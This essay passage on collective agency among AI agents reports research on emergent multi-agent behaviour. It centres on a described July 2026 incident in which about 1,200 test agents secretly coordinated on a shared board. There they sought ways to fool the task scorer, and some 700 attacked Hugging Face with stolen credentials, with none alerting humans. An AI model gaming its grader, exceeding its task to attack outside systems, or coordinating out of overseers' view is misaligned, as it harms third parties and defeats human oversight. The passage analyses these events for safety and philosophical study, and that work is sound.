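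Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom were on Kim's team, draw a much larger conclusion in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They say that picturing a future superintelligence as a single titanic mind is almost certainly wrong. They may be right, since developers already run many models together. But a society of separate models, each with its own task and information, would be quite different from the voices in DeepSeek-R1's traces, which all come from the same network.

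## Groups of AI agents

One AI agent can be a delegate, a constituent and a copy at once. Suppose a programming assistant starts five copies of itself to look for a bug and lets them vote on which fix to try. Each copy is a delegate because it works on the assistant's assignment, and a constituent because it belongs to the group that votes. All six run on the same model, so if one tends to make a certain mistake, the others probably do too. Copies of a model often have no equivalent of the law firm's partnership agreement, which names Bell, or its contract, which names Dunn. If they can exchange messages, they may form a group that nobody planned.

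### Abilities and goals that no member has

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term "emergent agency" for the possibility that systems that are harmless separately may, in combination, have abilities or goals of a quite different kind. They list abilities and goals as separate cases, and a group can have a new ability without a new goal.

Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that doesn't. The strong model wrote ordinary code, and the weak one then added a security flaw. The pair produced working but insecure programs about 40 per cent of the time, while neither model alone did so more than about 3 per cent of the time. Although the pair had this ability as a unit, its goal came from the people who had put it together.

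Clear examples of emergent goals are harder to find. Hammond and colleagues also cite Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), who had pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each algorithm learned by trial and error to increase its own profit. The algorithms could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the old price.

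From outside, the algorithms look like a cartel that wants high prices and punishes cheats. But we can also explain each algorithm's behaviour by its own profit, since cutting the price is unprofitable if the other will retaliate. Testing for an emergent ability is easier, because we only have to compare the group's abilities with those of its best member.

Hammond and colleagues note that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, which would miss both kinds of emergence. They say researchers still need to develop theories of emergent capabilities and emergent goals, as well as ways to monitor and intervene on collective agents. So nobody can yet predict, from tests of single agents, when a group of them will start to pursue a new goal.

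### Synergy in a guessing game

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. In the experiment, several copies of a language model each name a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies can't talk to each other, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

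Similar agents can have difficulty coordinating because they tend to make the same correction. Suppose three agents must guess numbers that add up to 50, and each guesses 20. The total is 60, so each lowers its guess by 10, and the new total is 30, which is too low. If only one of them had changed its guess, the total would have been right. The group therefore needs its members to behave differently, even though they have the same goal and receive the same feedback.

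Riedl compared three kinds of instructions. Some groups got only the rules of the game. In others, each agent also got a persona, a short description of who it was supposed to be. In the rest, the agents got personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl measured coordination using synergy, which is the information that the members' joint state gives about the group's future beyond what the members give individually. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and the next signal depends only on whether they match. Knowing one agent's choice doesn't help us predict the signal, but knowing both lets us predict it with certainty. Together, the choices carry one bit of information about the signal, all of which is synergy. If the agents always made the same choice, the information in their choices would be redundant, because we could get all of it from either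 one.

Groups that got only the rules showed strong synergy over time, but their members coordinated little with one another. Members given personas differed from one another in stable ways. Only the groups with both personas and the extra instruction combined such differences with guesses that complemented each other in reaching the target. The results held up when compared with simulated groups that had no coordination. They suggest that a few sentences in a prompt can change how a group of copies is organised.

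However, a group can have synergy without being an agent. If we replaced the two agents in the example with tossed coins, whether they matched would still contain one bit of synergy, though coins have no goals. We also can't tell from the measure which outcomes a group favours, so a group that reliably missed its target might score as high as one that reliably hit it. And ten copies that always acted alike would have no synergy, even if they all pursued a single goal. To find out whether a group has a goal, we would have to change what its choices lead to and see if it adapts. In Riedl's game, finding such a goal would not be surprising, because the researcher gave it to every member.

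### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

In July 2026, a much larger group formed without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone on its own task. About 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. Some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents organised themselves.

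The agents had a common interest because many of their tasks were faulty. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the automated scorer, and a trick that worked for one agent would probably work for the rest.

The main message board began with a request for help from an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the first agent sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The newcomer, known as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name, began to assign work to others, at first sending about 20 per cent of all the assignments on the board and two days later about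 5 per cent. Recipients often passed parts of their assignments on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. However, agents other than PHASEONE[big] coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules. They used "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone and "VETO" to block a plan, and an "owner" was responsible for a shared resource. In one case, a file that belonged to agent B disappeared, and B didn't respond to messages. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. D looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D.

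Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another agent had the same idea five hours later, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically within a day, though one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

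The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD.

Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers who had little budget left. One volunteer, KAM1196A, agreed at first, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. It decided to go ahead after a recruiter urged it to honour its commitment because the result could save hundreds of others. Not every agent put the group first. The agent that invented one of these experiments prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

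Refusals were rare. One agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. Another agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the plan after a different agent vetoed it as social engineering. No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered it.

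Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may make the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident.

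### Was the group an agent?

To apply Dennett's test, we check whether treating the group as an agent helps us predict what it does. Suppose an observer had known on 10 July that the group wanted a general way to pass impossible tasks and believed the scorer would check how each agent had found its answer. She could have predicted that the group would keep working even though it already knew how to produce the right answers, and that it would be drawn to anything that might reveal how the scorer worked. She would have been right, even though the group's belief was false. OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in the answers they had.

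But the observer could have made nearly the same prediction by ascribing that goal and that belief to each agent separately, just as we can predict that pedestrians will shelter from the rain. There is some support for this simpler explanation. An AI classified 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

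The group's goal does more to explain the risky experiments, since an agent that cared only about its own score would not end its run to inform others. But we could explain even these by instead ascribing to each volunteer a wish to help its peers. Nobody ran the better test that causal abstraction would require, such as telling the board the truth about the scorer and seeing whether all of its projects changed accordingly.

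List and Pettit's conditions require a group to have beliefs, motives and a way of acting on them. The board had something like beliefs. For example, the agents' workspaces sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that a shortage of memory caused the resets. Other agents then reported resets when memory was plentiful, and the theory lost support. An agent built a system to log later resets, and it posted regular updates to the board for everyone to use. This looks like a group revising its beliefs in response to evidence. The assignments served as motives, and the agents carried out many of them.

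The board had no way to settle what the group believed. One agent thought it had found a pattern in the resets and persuaded others to hurry their plans before the next wave, but the wave didn't come when the agent had predicted. Nothing determined whether that forecast was the group's view or just one agent's. The small team that looked after B's file meets the conditions better, because it had an owner, a rule about who could write, and a precedent for emergencies. The network may therefore have contained several small, short-lived group agents without being one itself.

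The whole network probably also lacked the commitment to rational unity that Rovane requires. KAM1196A weighed its own prospects against the group's, and the recruiter's appeal to its promise resembles a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. But many agents ignored HOLDs, and most joined a project without agreeing to anything. Several recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but one of them continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The board had no procedure for the group to consider and answer that objection.

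### The message board and the Board

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) argues that something new had formed, though not a full group agent. It distinguishes the message board, which just stored text, from "the Board", a social entity that the agents created by using the message board. Nobody designed the Board. It outlasted individual agents and contained different roles, and the agents treated its rules and requests as reasons for acting.

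Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's term for when members of a group produce an order that then constrains them as if it came from above. The agents created the HOLD convention by using it, and later arrivals found it already in force. To explain why KAM1196A went ahead, we need to know about its promise and the recruiter's reminder as well as its original task.

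That seems right, but it is a modest claim. Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which also exist only through what people do but still constrain them. People in a bakery queue treat the order of arrival as a reason to wait, but this doesn't make the queue an agent. Grinbaum agrees, noting that philosophical accounts of group agency require much more than coordination, and that the Board had porous boundaries, changing members and no unified procedure for making decisions. The essay places the Board somewhere between a corporate agent and a mere sum of individuals.

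Newspapers and websites gave simpler descriptions, which Grinbaum collects. They include a "swarm", an "organized collective", a "hierarchical quasi-government" and a "hive mind". These terms suggest quite different structures. A government has offices and a chain of command, and there is some evidence for both, but no agent was in charge of everything. The agents also used vetoes and reminders, which a hive mind would not need because its members would not disagree.

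Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a forbidden plan together. Their leader had feared that the others would back out and leave him to take the punishment. A "Hermon moment" is the retelling of a gradual process as if it had begun with such an oath. Starting the July story with PHASEONE10841's call for help would be this kind of retelling, because that agent was only asking for advice about its task, a different board had already been active for about five hours, and most of the rules came later.

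A more sceptical reading is that the agents acted alike mainly because they were similar. About 95 per cent were runs of a single internal research model, and many faced the same problem. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily. This reading explains why hundreds of agents joined the attack so quickly. It explains less well why D waited for a veto or why one agent gave up its plan to send an email, since in those cases similar agents had different goals and a rule settled the matter.

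### One model, many runs

If nearly all the agents in a group are runs of one model, we might ask whether there were ever many agents. Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after Pando, a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah. The trunks are genetically identical and grow from one root system, so Pando can count as a single organism. But if someone cuts down one trunk, the others stay standing, so a forester may find it more useful to count each trunk as a tree.

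Kulveit thinks AI systems are at least as hard to count. When we talk to a chatbot, the individual could be that conversation, the trained model behind it, or the whole family of models that share a name as developers update them. It could also be a character, since one model can play both a helpful assistant and a sneaky one, and developers could probably train a different model to play the same assistant. We might also sometimes treat all similar AI systems as one loosely coordinated whole. Kulveit compares this to European colonists, who changed entire continents in much the same direction without a common plan.

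The number of agents matters for safety methods that have AI systems check or compete with each other, because game theory gives different results depending on who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fence. A real fight is hard because you know too much about what each hand will do.

Copies of a model may have a similar problem or a similar advantage. In the earlier example of the farmers' two pumping machines, each farmer makes 99 if both machines pump moderately and 1 if both pump heavily. If only one pumps heavily, its owner makes 100 and the other farmer makes nothing. If the machines are copies, each might assign probability p to the other choosing as it does. If a machine also treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice, pumping moderately has an expected payoff of 99p, and pumping heavily has an expected payoff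 of p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 99p. Pumping moderately is better whenever p is above about 0.505, so the copies need only be slightly more likely to choose alike than differently.

This reasoning is controversial, because neither machine's choice causes the other's. A machine that considers only what its choice causes will pump heavily whatever p is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* leaves open which standard of rationality suits agents that interact with copies of themselves. Whether two copies count as one agent or two could therefore depend on the standard used.

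Copies also stop being alike once they have different information. In July, runs of the same model had different tasks, budgets and histories. They asked each other for help, made promises, and stopped one another's plans. They also sent tens of thousands of messages to share information, which a single agent would not have needed to do because it would already have had that information. But agents often understood messages that seem too brief for a stranger to follow, perhaps because the writer and the reader were the same model.

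One reader of Kulveit's essay thought that most of it repeated an earlier essay on language models as simulators of characters, which Kulveit denied. Another objected that a typical AI application doesn't fit any of Kulveit's categories. It passes work between several models that have different instructions and leave notes for one another, so it looks more like an organisation. The July board supports this objection, because it included runs of at least two models and its notes outlasted the agents that wrote them. A third reader suggested that if an AI system's idea of itself affects how it behaves, safety researchers should try to influence that idea, for instance by getting the system to identify with people as well as with other machines.

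### Goals and blame under each count

We don't have to count agents the same way for every purpose. We can say that a run, a model or a group "wanted" something, but each claim needs different evidence and calls for a different response.

| What we count | How many in July | A goal or tendency we might ascribe to it | How to change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | About 1,200 | Passing its own task | Stop it or restrict what it can do |
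| Models | At least two | Looking for a way to cheat when a task is impossible | Retrain or withdraw the model |
| The network | One, or several teams | Finding a trick that works for everyone | Close the board and delete its contents |

Two events during the incident show why all three rows matter. On 6 July, before the main test began, OpenAI replaced the shared service, which wiped an earlier message board that agents had been using. It restarted its tests the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July new runs were exchanging messages again. Deleting the board had not removed the tendency to create one. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising such boards since at least May.

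Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Their messages remained. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board and began signing messages as their predecessors had, so the group's conventions continued after the original runs ended.

Praise and blame are harder to assign. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, a reader asked for the name of the agent that refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it. If each run counts as a separate agent, that one does seem to deserve more credit than the others. But the same model probably produced both the refusal and hundreds of decisions to join, so if we are judging the model, it would be more accurate to say that it rarely refuses. Even a single run can be hard to judge, since the agent that vetoed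 the email had apparently found the stolen credentials that the group used against Hugging Face.

*How to Count AIs*, a law article, argues that when an AI causes harm, the first legal question is which AI did it. This is difficult to answer because AIs have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge, and because what looks like one agent is often several runs of different models. Suppose a court had ordered "the agent" that attacked Hugging Face to stop. An order against JAN183411, one of the main coordinators, would have had no effect after 12 July because that run was over, and an order against the model would have covered thousands of runs that never saw the board.

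A commenter on Kulveit's essay concluded that we should worry less about whom to blame and more about how to design systems that turn out well. That is sensible advice for engineers but doesn't help someone who has already suffered a loss. Grinbaum worries that talk of a "rogue AI collective" gives people a culprit and so draws attention away from those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. A run, a model and a message board have no money and can't answer for themselves in court, so anyone seeking compensation would have to seek it from the people and companies behind them.
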